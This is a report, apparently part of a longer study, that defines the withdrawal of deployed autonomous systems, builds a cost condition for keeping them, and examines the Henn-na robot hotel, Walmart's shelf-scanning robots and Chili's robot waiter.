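# Why deployed autonomous systems get withdrawn, and what that predicts for AI agents

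## What counts as a withdrawal, and the reasons for one

An autonomous system is a machine or program that does a job without a person directing each step. Examples include robots that patrol car parks, self-driving cars and software that answers customers' questions. Since the mid-2010s, companies and cities have deployed many of these systems among customers, staff and passers-by, and later withdrawn some of them. Often the system did its job badly. Some did the job passably but cost too much, and a few were working about as well as ever when their owners withdrew them.

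That history is relevant to AI agents, a newer kind of system that companies now use for customer service, office work and programming. These agents run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The evidence comes from eight cases: the robot-staffed Henn-na hotel in Japan, Walmart's shelf-scanning robots, security robots in American cities, cashierless checkout in Amazon's grocery stores, Cruise's robotaxis, automated order-taking at drive-throughs, customer service agents at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, and the AI agents that Meta and Amazon used internally in 2026.

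### Autonomous systems and LLM agents

Researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes the language model directing its own process and tool use. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, is stricter. It requires memory that persists between interactions, planning in several steps, the use of outside tools, and freedom to act without a person approving each step. A plain chatbot doesn't meet that standard, and neither does older automation, which has no language model. The memory requirement would also exclude some products that companies sell (and withdraw) as agents, so a looser definition is more useful. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language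 model chooses and carries out a series of actions using tools.

An agent can be set to act more or less on its own. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, an agent's tools determine what it can do in the world, while its configuration determines how long it continues without a person's prompt. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes one imagined agent, with the same model and tools, at five levels of user involvement to argue that developers can choose autonomy separately from capability. The owner of a troublesome agent can therefore leave it in place and make it ask permission, an option that the owner of a hotel robot mostly lacks. Requiring permission is one kind of rollback, which means switching off or restricting a software agent after launch, sometimes only temporarily.

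### What a withdrawal is

A withdrawal is the full or partial removal of an autonomous system from a job it was already doing for real users. This is narrower than the usual terms. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) uses "abandonment" for any organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system, including systems that were never deployed. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) listed 61 automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled, but only 31 had been in use. Of the other 30, which fall outside this definition or at its edge, 18 were banned in advance, nine ended after a pilot or test, and three stopped in development.

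A withdrawal can be full or partial. In a partial withdrawal, the system is removed from some sites or tasks and stays in others. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept the rest. Uber stopped its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later continued in Pittsburgh. Chappidi and Singh left such cases out of their count because the system had survived in some form. There is a reasonable argument for this. *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance* (Soliman and Rinta-Kahila, 2020), which reviewed 55 studies of people and organisations giving up information systems, argues that using something less is still using it. That seems right for a person who opens Facebook less often, but a chain that takes its robots out of 400 stores and keeps them in 100 has ended the robots' job in 400 places. A robot that works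 shorter hours in the same store has not been withdrawn at all.

News reports often confuse withdrawals with similar events. One is an expired pilot, where the buyer lets a trial lapse at its end date. This suggests that the trial did not persuade the buyer to pay for more, which is weaker evidence than a decision to remove a system the buyer had already committed to. Another is a change of supplier, where the buyer keeps the automation but replaces the vendor. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila point out that someone who swaps one web browser for another has not given up web browsers. A third is a reversed staffing plan, where a company learns that it overestimated a system meant to replace people, and rehires them or cancels the job cuts while continuing to use the system.

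### The causes

Brittleness means performing well on expected inputs but failing sharply on unusual ones. A delivery robot might cross a thousand dry pavements and then stop at a garden hose. Its average performance would still look excellent, so a demonstration or short trial can easily miss the problem.

When a brittle machine stops, somebody has to rescue it. Hidden human workload is the work people do, unseen by the customer or buyer, to keep a supposedly automated system running. It may include remote assistance, in which people advise a machine or confirm its choices from a distance without steering it continuously. The usual measure of brittleness and the work it creates is the intervention rate, which is the share of tasks in which a person must step in, or the number of times per mile. Hidden workload depends on how brittle the machine is, but also on who rescues it and whose accounts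 show the wages.

Customer rejection means that users, staff or the public refuse a system, even if it does its task. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rejection need not depend on how many errors a system makes. In the experiment, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin, then bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss. Each bet was scored from −5 (sure of the coin) to +5 (sure of the robot). Scores fell by an average of 3.4 points after people saw the robot fumble the bottle, and by 2.5 after they saw it freeze. They fell by only 0.7 when it binned a stapler instead of the bottle, and not at all when it threw away a reusable thermos, which 42% of those viewers thought was a success. The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak (an adjusted p-value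 of 0.068, narrowly missing the researchers' threshold of 0.05), and participants watched videos rather than encountering the robot while shopping. Still, a robot seems to lose more goodwill by being clumsy than by smoothly doing the wrong thing. People's confidence also recovered quickly. After two successful runs, 95% of participants bet on the robot with at least middling confidence.

Running cost covers the lease, repairs, maintenance, computing and integration needed to keep a system in service. It can lead an operator to withdraw a system even when customers like it and it rarely needs help.

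The last two causes have little to do with how well the system works, so a list of technical failures would miss them. One is a better substitute, such as a cheaper machine, a simpler method, or ordinary staff with better tools. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila's review includes a study of companies that dropped systems that had once suited them well, because the business or the economy had changed. The other is lost permission, where a regulator, court or legislature forbids the use. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Legal action was a factor in 19 of the 61 cancellations that Redden and colleagues found, and in nine of those it was a city council's ban. Going through the courts can be slow and expensive. Johnson and colleagues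 report that lawyers for people on Medicaid in Idaho worked 2,000 hours to get a settlement over one benefits algorithm.

### When a system is worth keeping

A single condition ties these causes together. On cost alone, a system is worth keeping while

$$m + r \cdot h + e \cdot L + d < b$$

Here *m* is the machine's cost per task, *r* is the share of tasks that need human help, and *h* is the cost of helping each time. The share of tasks that fail unnoticed is *e*, and *L* is the average loss from each such failure. The business lost per task is *d*. On the right, *b* is the cost per task of the best alternative, often a person doing the job.

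| Cause | Effect on the condition |
|---|---|
| Brittleness | *r* rises where someone catches the failure, *e* where nobody does |
| Hidden human workload | *r·h* is larger than the buyer believes |
| Customer rejection | *d* rises, and *r* too if customers insist on a person |
| Running cost | *m* rises, or does not fall as planned |
| Better substitute | *b* falls |
| Lost permission | The owner may not run the system at any cost; a milder order, such as a compulsory human attendant, pushes *r* towards 100% |

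An example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off. Suppose a person does the task for $1.00 and the machine for $0.40, each rescue costs $0.80, 1% of tasks fail unnoticed at an average loss of $10, and no customers leave. Unnoticed failures then cost $0.10 per task, which leaves $0.50 to spend on rescues, so the system breaks even when people step in on 62.5% of tasks. Even a machine that needed help on half its tasks would save $0.10 per task.

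The break-even rescue rate falls when other terms change. If the machine loses business worth $0.10 per task, the rate drops to 50%. Raising unnoticed failures from 1% to 2% has the same effect, so one more percentage point of unnoticed failures does as much harm as 12.5 more points of rescues. If the machine stays the same but someone else offers the service for $0.70, the break-even rate is 25%, and a system that was comfortably worth having at 40% should be withdrawn. If the $0.40 is a fixed lease spread over many tasks and trade halves, *m* doubles to $0.80, and the system is worth keeping only if it needs help on no more than one task in eight.

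*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on paid professional work, uses a similar sum. It adds the model's time, the time an expert needs to review the draft, and the time to do the task by hand when the draft is not good enough. Including review and rework reduces the calculated benefit of using the model. The expert reviews every draft, so review time applies to all tasks and belongs with *m*. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, calculates that because review took 27% as long as doing the job, even an instant and flawless model could make the work at most about 3.7 times faster.

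The same paper points out that GDPval assumes perfect review, but any finite review misses some errors, and the cost of those errors goes unmeasured. This is probably the term that owners know least about, and the invented numbers show why. If review costs 27% of a $1.00 job, the owner spends $0.27 per task to prevent losses they believe average $0.10. A sensible owner skips the review, and then can't find out that the $0.10 estimate was wrong without checking a sample.

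The condition leaves some things out. Because *L* is an average, a 1% chance of losing $10 counts the same as a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1,000, yet an owner may survive many small losses but not one large one. The condition also omits the cost of switching. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila found that tight technical integration and the risks of replacement discourage organisations from making the change, so a system can stay in use after it stops paying for itself. And *b* depends on having a fallback, meaning the people, skills and procedures that can take over when a system stops. A company that has dismissed those people must include the cost of rehiring them.

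### Stated reasons and deciding causes

Owners do not always explain a withdrawal, and the explanations they give can be incomplete. Johnson and colleagues followed 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which had ended with the owner dropping the system in at least one place. Few owners published a reason. Those that did often named the harms, but the researchers suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts also influenced the decisions, though public sources do not show this. Companies have motives to word their explanations carefully, because announcing the end of a trial offends a supplier less than announcing that the robots did not work, and high cost is safer to admit than danger when someone may sue.

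A factor is the deciding cause of a withdrawal if the owner would probably have kept the system had that factor alone turned out as planned. The comparison is with the owner's plan rather than an ideal, because an owner would keep almost any system that was free and worked perfectly. Timing often helps identify the deciding cause. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a tool for predicting child maltreatment when it decided to stop, two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story. The tool is unlikely to have become much worse in those two weeks, which suggests that the story prompted the decision. A supplier's stated reason can also help. Canadian police forces lost access to Clearview AI's facial recognition because the company stopped offering it there, and the company told privacy regulators that it was doing so in response to their joint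 investigation, which points to regulatory pressure rather than a purely commercial choice.

The test does not always identify a single factor. If people step in on 55% of the invented system's tasks and it loses $0.10 of custom per task, it costs $1.04 per task against $1.00 for the alternative. Either winning back the customers or cutting the intervention rate to 49% would save it, so both factors pass. Sometimes no factor passes. If a city bans a system that was already losing money, neither lifting the ban nor fixing the costs would have been enough on its own to keep it in service. In such cases, several causes together decided the outcome. Redden and colleagues recorded 147 contributing factors across their 61 cancellations, about 2.4 each, so mixed cases are probably common.

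### How the cases were chosen

In each of the eight cases, a system was doing a job for real users, its owner removed it or cut it back (or was widely reported to have done so), and the owner, a regulator or the press made enough information public to argue about the reasons. The last requirement favors famous failures, which makes the sample biased.

Chappidi and Singh's work gives some idea of how biased public collections of cases are. They gathered reasons for abandonment from a public database of AI incidents and from a separate survey of people who build AI systems. In the database, ethical concerns contributed to 81 of 91 abandonments, and shortages of money, skills or computing to only 4. In the survey, the shortages came up in 9 of 17 cases and ethical concerns in 3. Some of the gap arises because the survey is tiny, includes five projects that went ahead although the respondent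 thought they should have stopped, and covers many projects that ended before launch, while 85% of the database cases ended after it. Much of the rest is presumably because reporters can find out about a discriminatory algorithm more easily than about a budget decision. Running cost and better substitutes are therefore likely to be more common reasons for withdrawal than any collection of public cases suggests.

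No one can calculate a withdrawal rate from such a collection either. The 91 abandonments came from 2,109 database entries, but those entries are incidents and controversies, not systems in service, and they will seldom include a robot that a manager quietly returns at the end of its lease. Johnson and colleagues had a comparison group, since 16 of their 40 systems were still running despite the campaigns against them. Eight cases chosen because they were withdrawals have no comparison group, so they can show that a cause can end a deployment, and how, but not how often it does.

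## The robot hotel: Henn-na, 2015–2019

The Henn-na Hotel, whose name means "strange hotel", opened on 17 July 2015 at Huis Ten Bosch, a theme park in Sasebo, southwestern Japan. Hideo Sawada, president of the travel company HIS, which owns the hotel, wanted it to be the most efficient in the world. He told the *Guardian* that he wanted robots to make up 90% of the staff, according to Gizmodo's *Robots Ruin Robot Hotel*. The main purpose was to save on wages (Fortune, 2015). The surrounding countryside was also severely short of workers, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* (2019), and the managers hoped that robots would attract foreign tourists.

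The hotel started with 72 rooms and about 80 robots. Guests liked the robots, so the managers added more for entertainment, including a troupe of humanoid and dog robots that danced in the lobby, and the total reached 243. By January 2019 the hotel had removed more than half of them.

Most of that fall probably came from removing Churi, the bedside assistant in every room. A spokesman for Huis Ten Bosch said its removal had greatly reduced the number of robots (Harrington, *Are these the first robot redundancies?*, 2019). The trade magazine Hotel Owner gives the hotel's planned size as 144 rooms. If each had a Churi, the assistants made up 59% of the 243 robots, and removing them alone would have produced the headline figure. The hotel also dropped other machines. *ロボットホテルの可能性と課題* (Kodama, 2020), which compares Henn-na with a conventional business hotel chain, reports that 16 kinds of robot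 went out of use. It also lists a Japanese newspaper article from January 2019 that reported a drop from 27 kinds to 15.

Most accounts of the removal repeat the Journal's report, which draws on Sawada, the hotel's general manager, one other staff member and four named guests. Some added errors. Inquirer Technology's *Japan hotel fires 'annoying' robot staff and replaces them with humans* (2019) wrongly placed the hotel in Tokyo, and Hotel Management Network listed the dinosaurs at the check-in desk among the removed robots, which the Journal had not reported. We can still be confident that the hotel removed robots, because the spokesman confirmed it to Harrington, Gizmodo found similar complaints in guest reviews from 2016 and 2017, and Kodama's references include an October 2018 article in which the broadcaster FNN asked why the hotel had so few robots left. The explanations for why individual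 robots were removed depend mostly on the Journal.

### What went wrong with each robot

Churi was a doll with a tulip-shaped head that could hold simple conversations and adjust the lights and heating on command. It woke one guest, Yoshihisa Ishikawa, every few hours by asking him to repeat his request. At 6 a.m. he realized that it was responding to his snoring. The device was brittle because it could handle spoken commands but failed on snoring, a common sound in a bedroom. The Journal reports this as one man's experience. Kodama's retelling goes further and gives complaints of this kind as the reason the hotel got rid of half its robots.

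Churi also failed to answer simple questions, such as when the theme park opened. Takeyoshi Oe, the general manager, suggested that its age was a problem. Churi had been in service for four years, and he noted that many people get a new phone every couple of years. Guests were comparing Churi with Siri and Alexa, so it could become obsolete without getting any worse. In the cost condition, obsolescence can lose the owner business even if the intervention rate stays the same.

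Churi's reputation partly fits this explanation. Makery's *I spent a night at the robot hotel in Nagasaki* (2016) reports that it took several tries in English to get Churi to turn off the lights, yet it was the hotel's most popular robot and guests could buy a toy version. By 2019, Sawada said it had "a bad reputation". But Gizmodo quotes a guest who had already complained in 2016 that the robot spoke during conversations and could not help when needed. Churi seems to have been a poor assistant from early on, and the better assistants on guests' phones probably made guests less forgiving.

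The managers made all of this worse by leaving telephones out of the rooms. They expected Churi to handle guests' requests but hadn't first found out whether it could. After an angry exchange with Churi in 2017, Atsushi Nishiguchi had to call the hotel's main number on his own mobile phone to reach a person. A bedside phone would have made Churi's bad answers much less of a nuisance.

The hotel's main concierge robot was badly suited to its job, because guests can ask a concierge almost anything and the robot had little information. Guests asked about flight schedules and sights in nearby cities, and it couldn't answer. These are ordinary questions for a concierge, so brittleness is the wrong word for the failure. The hotel removed the robot, and after that a member of staff usually answered questions in the lobby.

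The two robot velociraptors at the check-in desk did less than they appeared to, because a touchscreen terminal handled most of the process. According to Kodama, guests pressed a numbered button, filled in a paper form on the robot's spoken instructions, then moved to the terminal, which issued the key card. Staff had to step in to copy foreign guests' passports. Check-in was also a poor choice of task, since a hotel trying to attract foreign tourists should have expected to handle passports regularly. The hotel kept the dinosaurs anyway. A magazine published by the Government of Japan (2016) described the dinosaur receptionist as very popular with both children and adults.

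The hotel stopped using its two luggage carriers, which could reach only about two dozen of its more than 100 rooms. They needed flat surfaces, could malfunction if they got wet on the way to the annex buildings, and tended to get stuck when they tried to pass each other. The last two problems were brittleness, but the limited reach made the task a bad choice, which the managers could have discovered from a map of the site. Even if the carriers had never broken down, somebody else would have had to take the bags to most of the rooms.

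Wear and upkeep were the main problem with the dancing robots. Toshifumi Nakamura, who stayed in mid-2016, when the hotel had been open for only about a year, recalled that about half of the puppy-sized ones were broken or needed charging. The dancers had never replaced any human work, so every repair and recharge added to the staff's workload.

One machine, a large mechanical arm that moved luggage into and out of storage boxes, did well. Robots of this type normally load boxes in warehouses, and the hotel gave this one almost the same job, with 49 boxes and no need to understand guests or cross wet paths.

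### The work the robots created

Oe told the Journal that problems piled up as the hotel added robots, and that the hotel increased overtime to handle the extra work. In an interview broadcast by New Hampshire Public Radio (2019), the Journal's reporter said the seven human staff spent most of their time recharging robots or helping guests when the robots failed. The hotel had 243 robots, about 35 for each staff member. Guests also frequently called staff about the robots, and one employee of three years found the job easier once the calls stopped. The Huis Ten Bosch spokesman also told Harrington that having too many robots placed a burden on staff.

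Despite this, the hotel seems to have used less labour than an ordinary one. *Tasks and Values* (Ema 2018) puts its staff at about a third of what it would otherwise have been. If seven people were a third, a conventional hotel would have needed 21. Even if overtime had added 50% to everyone's hours, the seven would have worked the hours of ten or eleven people. The calculation is rough, and the two sources may not count the same staff. But it suggests that the hidden workload reduced the labour saving without eliminating it, which would explain why the hotel removed some robots and kept others.

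Osawa, Ema and colleagues' *Analysis of robot hotel* (2017) examined how the hotel had rearranged work between people and robots. Their multidisciplinary research group, AIR, studied the hotel through a site visit and interviews. In an earlier article about the visit, *「変なホテル」訪問* (2016), the group called the arrangement a "robot main model", in which robots were the main staff and people supported them.

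To make this work, the hotel split jobs into smaller tasks. In an example Ema cites from the AIR group's research, robots cleaned the corridors, which needed constant attention, while people cleaned the bedrooms, where guests are more sensitive about dirt. People also managed and maintained the robots, and Ema expects that to continue even if the robots improve. The group also found that it took ingenuity to adapt the building, the technology and people's skills to one another, and that some staff and guests did not adapt to the robots. Interviews at a single hotel can show how work was divided between people and robots, but they are weak evidence of how much work the robots saved.

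The group also reported that the managers had redefined good service as high productivity and not interfering with guests. Churi, a bedside device that spoke without being asked, was a strange addition to a hotel run on that principle.

### What guests thought

Bhimasta and Kuo (2019), in *What causes the adoption failure of service robots?*, used guests' complaints to investigate why the robots were removed. They collected 250 negative reviews from four booking sites, grouped them into six themes, including human intervention, usefulness and embodiment (the robots' physical form), and drew six recommendations for designers. The study shows that many more guests were dissatisfied than the few the Journal interviewed, but a sample of only negative reviews can't show how common dissatisfaction was. Guests also don't see a hotel's repair bills or overtime records, so their reviews are better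 evidence of why they disliked the robots than of why the owner removed them.

Leung (2022), in *Konnichiwa, Mr. Robot*, observed a warmer response at a Henn-na hotel in Tokyo that had been open for less than a month. Over two evenings in May 2018, she watched 24 people in the lobby for a total of two hours. More than half complimented the humanoid receptionists on first seeing them, but guests were disappointed by how little the robots interacted. The receptionists played recorded messages when somebody approached and had no speech recognition. The sample was tiny, with only two groups of guests interviewed. Still, the contrast suggests why the early enthusiasm in Sasebo misled the managers, since people can admire a robot on arrival and be tired of it by the next morning.

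### The owner's verdict and the hotels today

Sawada concluded that in some places robots "aren't needed—or just annoy people". He told the Journal that many jobs were currently suited only to humans, but that he had not given up on a hotel without human staff. The company kept opening hotels, though far fewer than he had planned. At the launch he said the chain would have 100 properties by 2021, according to *Henn-na Hotel*, a page by the consultancy Horwath HTL. Leung counted 17 that year, and Horwath HTL says about 20 are operating in 2026.

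Kodama reports that the company replaced all the Churi units with RoBoHoN, a small humanoid robot made by Sharp, which had also worked on Churi. The company evidently still wanted a talking assistant in some bedrooms, so replacing Churi was closer to a change of product than removing the concierge or the luggage carriers was. In October 2019 a news report said that a malicious guest could tamper with Tapia, a different assistant at the hotel near Tokyo Disneyland, and later watch and listen to other guests remotely. The company removed the robots for inspection, found no malicious software and added protection against unauthorized access.

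The chain now uses robots more sparingly. WIRED's *Want a Different Kind of Work Trip?* (2025) reports about 150 robots across 14 hotels, or roughly 11 per hotel, compared with 243 in Sasebo alone at the peak. Most accounts of the current hotels focus on the robot receptionists, which are humanoids in some branches and dinosaurs in others. Guests check in on a tablet, and in the Tokyo hotel that Leung studied, self-service kiosks scanned passports and issued room keys. The robots at the desk are therefore largely decorative, and can do little to delay check-in even if they disappoint a guest who wants a conversation.

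WIRED reports that headcount at some of the hotels has fallen from about 40 to around eight, but does not break down how much of the reduction came from robots, self-service terminals or simpler service. People still do much of the physical work. The *Telegraph*'s *The hotels hiring robots to cut their wage bills* (2026) describes "stagehands" at a Tokyo branch who tidy bedrooms, water plants and deal with mishaps. At the 117-room hotel in Hamamatsucho, also in Tokyo, the general manager may be the only person working on site during the quiet hours around lunch. Guests can reach him by phone.

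## Shelf-scanning robots at Walmart, 2017–2020

Unlike many of the robots at Henn-na, the shelf scanners in Walmart's American stores seem to have done their job. Bossa Nova Robotics, a Carnegie Mellon University spinoff, built them to find missing products and wrong prices. In January 2020 Walmart announced that it would have them in 1,000 stores. That November it withdrew them from the 500 or so stores using them.

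### How the robots worked

Each robot had a low, wheeled body and a tower that brought it to about six feet. Sarjoun Skaff, Bossa Nova's founder, explained in Supply Chain LEAD Podcast's *The Bossa Nova Shelf Scanning Robot Story (Part 1)* (2024) why it carried a column of 15 cameras. Each camera had to zoom in to read the barcodes on price tags, which narrowed its view, and had to sit level with the shelf to see products at the back. Bright lights allowed very short exposures, which kept the pictures sharp while the robot moved. One aisle produced about 4,000 images, which software stitched into long panoramas.

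The software then compared each price tag with the shelf behind it to find products that were out of stock or in the wrong place. It could also check the price on the tag against the price at the till. The robot couldn't fix any of these problems, so it alerted the staff, who restocked the shelf or changed the tag.

Each robot went down every aisle three times a day, according to *Why Walmart Is Testing Robots In Stores* (Vanian, 2018). *Walmart Is Putting Shelf-Scanning Robots in Over 50 U.S. Stores* (Reuters, 2017) reports that employees had time to scan the shelves only about twice a week. A Walmart executive told Reuters that the robots were three times faster and significantly more accurate. These figures describe the scanning, but Walmart wanted fuller shelves and more sales. When the Los Angeles Times (2020) asked how much the robots had reduced out-of-stock products, another executive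 would say only that the measure had improved.

Bossa Nova began working with Walmart in 2014, and its robots were in 50 stores in 2017 and 350 by 2019, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Bossa Nova robots will be in 1,000 Walmart stores this year* (2020). A January 2020 plan would have added another 650. On 2 November 2020, Walmart confirmed that it had ended the relationship. Most reports put the robots in about 500 stores at that point, though Bossa Nova veterans now say 600. By either count, Walmart had completed less than half of the planned expansion.

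Walmart's decision counts as a withdrawal rather than an expired pilot because the robots were doing a daily job in hundreds of stores and Walmart had publicly committed to hundreds more. Business Insider did call it the end of a 500-store trial, and The Robot Report notes that Walmart let a five-year contract expire.

### Why Walmart dropped them

Walmart has never publicly explained the decision, according to Automated Warehouse's *Sam's Club adds inventory scanning to fleet of floor cleaning robots*. In a statement, Walmart said it had learned a lot and would keep testing other technology. The reported reasons come from unnamed sources, who told the Wall Street Journal that Walmart had found during the pandemic that people could get similar results to the robots. Customers were ordering more groceries online, so more staff were walking the aisles collecting them and could report missing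 items as they went. One source said Walmart had told Bossa Nova that it saw an improvement in stores with robots, but not "enough of an improvement", as quoted in Robitzki's *Walmart Is Giving Up on Its Inventory Robots*.

Skaff has since supported the main point under his own name, telling the Supply Chain LEAD Podcast that his company "got out-competed by the crowd". Pickers who couldn't find an item scanned its price tag to report it, just as the robots did, so the robots added less. Skaff has a motive to blame the pandemic rather than his product, and the Journal's sources may have included people at Bossa Nova, so the two accounts may not be independent. Still, he was well placed to know, and the explanation fits the timing.

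In December 2019, a month before Walmart announced the expansion, it already had more than 50,000 pickers serving nearly 3,100 pickup locations (Ward, 2019, *Walmart to Test Drive Autonomous Grocery Deliveries with Nuro*). That is about 16 per location. The pickers were already a source of information, and they became a much better one because of the pandemic.

The cost of the best alternative, *b* in the cost condition, fell because stores were already paying pickers to fill orders, and the pickers' reports of missing items cost almost nothing extra. As a made-up example, suppose a store has 100 gaps on its shelves, the staff notice 20, and the robot finds 90% of the rest, adding 72. If pickers raise the staff's total to 70, the same robot adds only 27, although it works as well as before.

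The pickers' information was probably not as complete. Mike Graen, the podcast's host and a former Walmart employee, guessed that online customers might order only 20% or 30% of a store's products. Pickers would rarely check the others, and by the time they found a gap, a customer had already missed out. In RetailWire's *Will Walmart's decision to scrap robots have far-ranging effects?* (2020), the retail commentator Peter Charness wondered how well pickers under time pressure would report problems. However, stores lose the most sales when the most frequently ordered products run out, so pickers could provide much of the value while checking a minority of the shelves.

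The better substitute was probably the deciding cause. Ten months before withdrawing the robots, Walmart was planning to roughly triple their number, and nothing suggests that they became worse in the meantime. The main doubt is whether the robots were already disappointing before the pandemic. "Not enough of an improvement" could mean that they were, and Walmart has published no sales or stock figures that would rule this out.

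The Journal also reported that John Furner, the head of Walmart's US business, worried about how shoppers would react to the robots. Business Insider attributes this claim to one of the unnamed sources. Even if true, his worry is weak evidence that customers rejected the robots. Bossa Nova's chief business officer said in 2018 that shoppers at the first store had gawked at the robot and later ignored it, though teenagers elsewhere had kicked the machines. Robitzki, summarizing a Washington Post story, reports that the scanner had startled customers by coming up behind them. Neither account shows that Walmart lost any business. Walmart also kept another large robot that worked in the same aisles.

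### The floor scrubbers that stayed

That robot was the Auto-C, a self-driving floor scrubber that Walmart had been deploying faster than the scanners. Walker (2019), writing for the company, announced 1,500 more scrubbers and 300 more scanners.

Workers at a store in Marietta, Georgia, said their scrubbers broke down, needed regular retraining and took strange detours, according to the Daily Herald's *As Walmart turns to robots*. An employee also had to prepare the area and map the route. Brittleness therefore doesn't easily explain why Walmart kept the scrubbers and dropped the scanners.

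A better explanation is that the scrubber's benefit was easier to measure. Before it arrived, an employee at each US store spent two hours a day riding a scrubbing machine, according to Walmart (2018). A manager can subtract the time staff spend preparing and rescuing the robot from those 730 hours a year per store. The scanner's main benefit was extra sales from fuller shelves. To estimate this, Walmart would have needed to compare stores with and without robots, then separate the robots' effect from everything else that changes sales.

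The scrubber also finished its task, whereas the scanner only listed work for employees to do. A list of gaps saves staff from looking for them, so Neil Saunders, a retail analyst, was too harsh when he told RetailWire that doing only part of the job was "pretty useless". But the list has no value if nobody has time to restock. The pandemic also gave Walmart no cheap substitute for the scrubber, because employees picking groceries don't clean the floor as they go.

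Walmart continued robotic scanning at its warehouse chain, Sam's Club. Twelve days before the Bossa Nova news, the robot software company Brain Corp announced that Sam's Club was expanding a trial of shelf scanners mounted on floor scrubbers, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Brain Corp Expands Commercial Relationship with Sam's Club* (2020). By October 2022 Sam's Club had fitted them to almost 600 scrubbers, as Walmart's *Sam's Club Finalizes National Deployment of 'Inventory Scan'* (2022) reports. The scrubber already travels around the club, and cleaning justifies most of its cost, so the scanning has to pay only for an extra tower and its software, which means a lower *m* in the cost condition.

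Sam's Club is an imperfect comparison because it has wider aisles, fewer products and goods stacked on pallets, so the same device might not pay for itself in an ordinary Walmart. But the company evidently still thought that shelf data collected by robots was worth having at the right price.

### A supplier with one main customer

Bossa Nova had raised $120 million from investors, earned more than $90 million in revenue and grown to 230 people before it lost Walmart. The loss led it to lay off about half of its staff, according to one of the Journal's sources, and to wind up its European business. Crowe (2021), in *Bossa Nova de-emphasizes robots in 'retail AI' rebrand*, found that the company's website barely mentioned robots by December 2021. The company was now promoting software that could analyse shelf photographs from any source, and a mobile app was the main way to take them. In effect,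 it had switched to relying on people already in the store, the kind of substitute that had beaten its robots.

ABI Research's *The Bossa Nova/Walmart Fallout* (2020) argues that this sort of relationship distorts prices. Young robotics companies often need Walmart's name to attract other buyers more than Walmart needs their products, so Walmart can demand a price too low to sustain the supplier. ABI gives no figures for Bossa Nova's contract, so this may not have happened there. If it did, Walmart decided the robots weren't worth keeping even at a discount, and they would have been harder to justify at a price that covered the supplier's costs.

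Some of those costs were for human work that shoppers and store staff would rarely have seen. Bossa Nova's technicians and engineers spent their days making sure that robots across the country could navigate the aisles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Bossa Nova demonstrates shelf scanning robot to local Pittsburgh students*. Another company, NCR, installed and maintained the robots. A buyer may not notice this work while the supplier and its investors are paying for it, but someone eventually has to cover the cost.

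ABI considered Bossa Nova's rival Badger Technologies more resilient because it had several customers. That protects a supplier if one buyer cancels, but it wouldn't have made Walmart's robots a better alternative to the workers who picked online orders.

### Chili's and its robot waiter

The restaurant chain Chili's withdrew a robot, Rita, even though human staff had not become better at the same work. Rita seated guests, carried food, cleared tables and sang "Happy Birthday". In 2022 Chili's expanded it from 10 trial restaurants to 61, then halted the rollout four months later, in August. The chain planned to remove every Rita that November, according to The Star.

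A spokeswoman for Brinker, the chain's owner, said the robots were too slow to keep up with service. Kevin Hochman, who had become chief executive in June, said he could not see "a line of sight to a return". These are probably two descriptions of the same problem, since a faster robot might have let waiters serve more tables and so earned back its cost. Rather than invest in the Rita robots, Hochman preferred to look at kitchen equipment that would shorten cooking times, which could also free up tables sooner.

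Customer reactions seem to have mattered less. Nearly 60% of the diners Chili's surveyed said Rita did not improve their visit, but they did not necessarily think it made the visit worse. Rita's maker, Bear Robotics, said its research found that most staff liked the robot, although staff can like a machine that doesn't pay for itself. Many customers at BurgerFi, a burger chain, enjoyed its robot waiter, Patty, but the company's technology chief called it a huge investment for "an extra pair of hands".

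A robot's help is worth more to an owner who can't find staff. Rachel's Kitchen, a small chain in Las Vegas, introduced another Bear Robotics machine when it was struggling to hire, and still used it to carry food to large tables. The robot couldn't open doors or work outside in the sun, but the owner kept it and had the staff work around these limits.

### Shelf scanning since 2020

Walmart now divides the scanner's old job among several tools. Since 2021, staff have used VizPick, an augmented-reality tool that helps them find goods to bring out from the back room. In 2025 the company was testing a version that also reads radio tags on clothing, according to Walmart (2025). Digital price labels were in more than 2,300 stores by June 2026 and were due in all US stores by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Key takeaways from Walmart Associates Week* (2026). Stores can update these labels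 all at once overnight, so a returning Bossa Nova robot would probably find fewer wrong prices to report.

At Sam's Club, the scrubbers read radio tags in the clothing section once a day and alert staff to missing sizes, according to Retail Brew's *Four pieces of technology Walmart is using to keep stores in shape*. A Sam's Club manager said employees no longer had to count the clothing tables several times a day.

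Other grocers kept robots that only scan shelves. Schnucks, a Midwestern chain, expanded Tally, a robot made by Bossa Nova's competitor Simbe, to all its stores. ShopRite had Tally in 20 stores in 2022 and planned to add it to more. Scale may explain the difference. Karen Wong, another of RetailWire's commentators, observed that retailers large enough to use robots are often large enough to have their own picking teams. A chain with fewer pickers would learn less about its shelves from them, so a robot could still be worth its cost.

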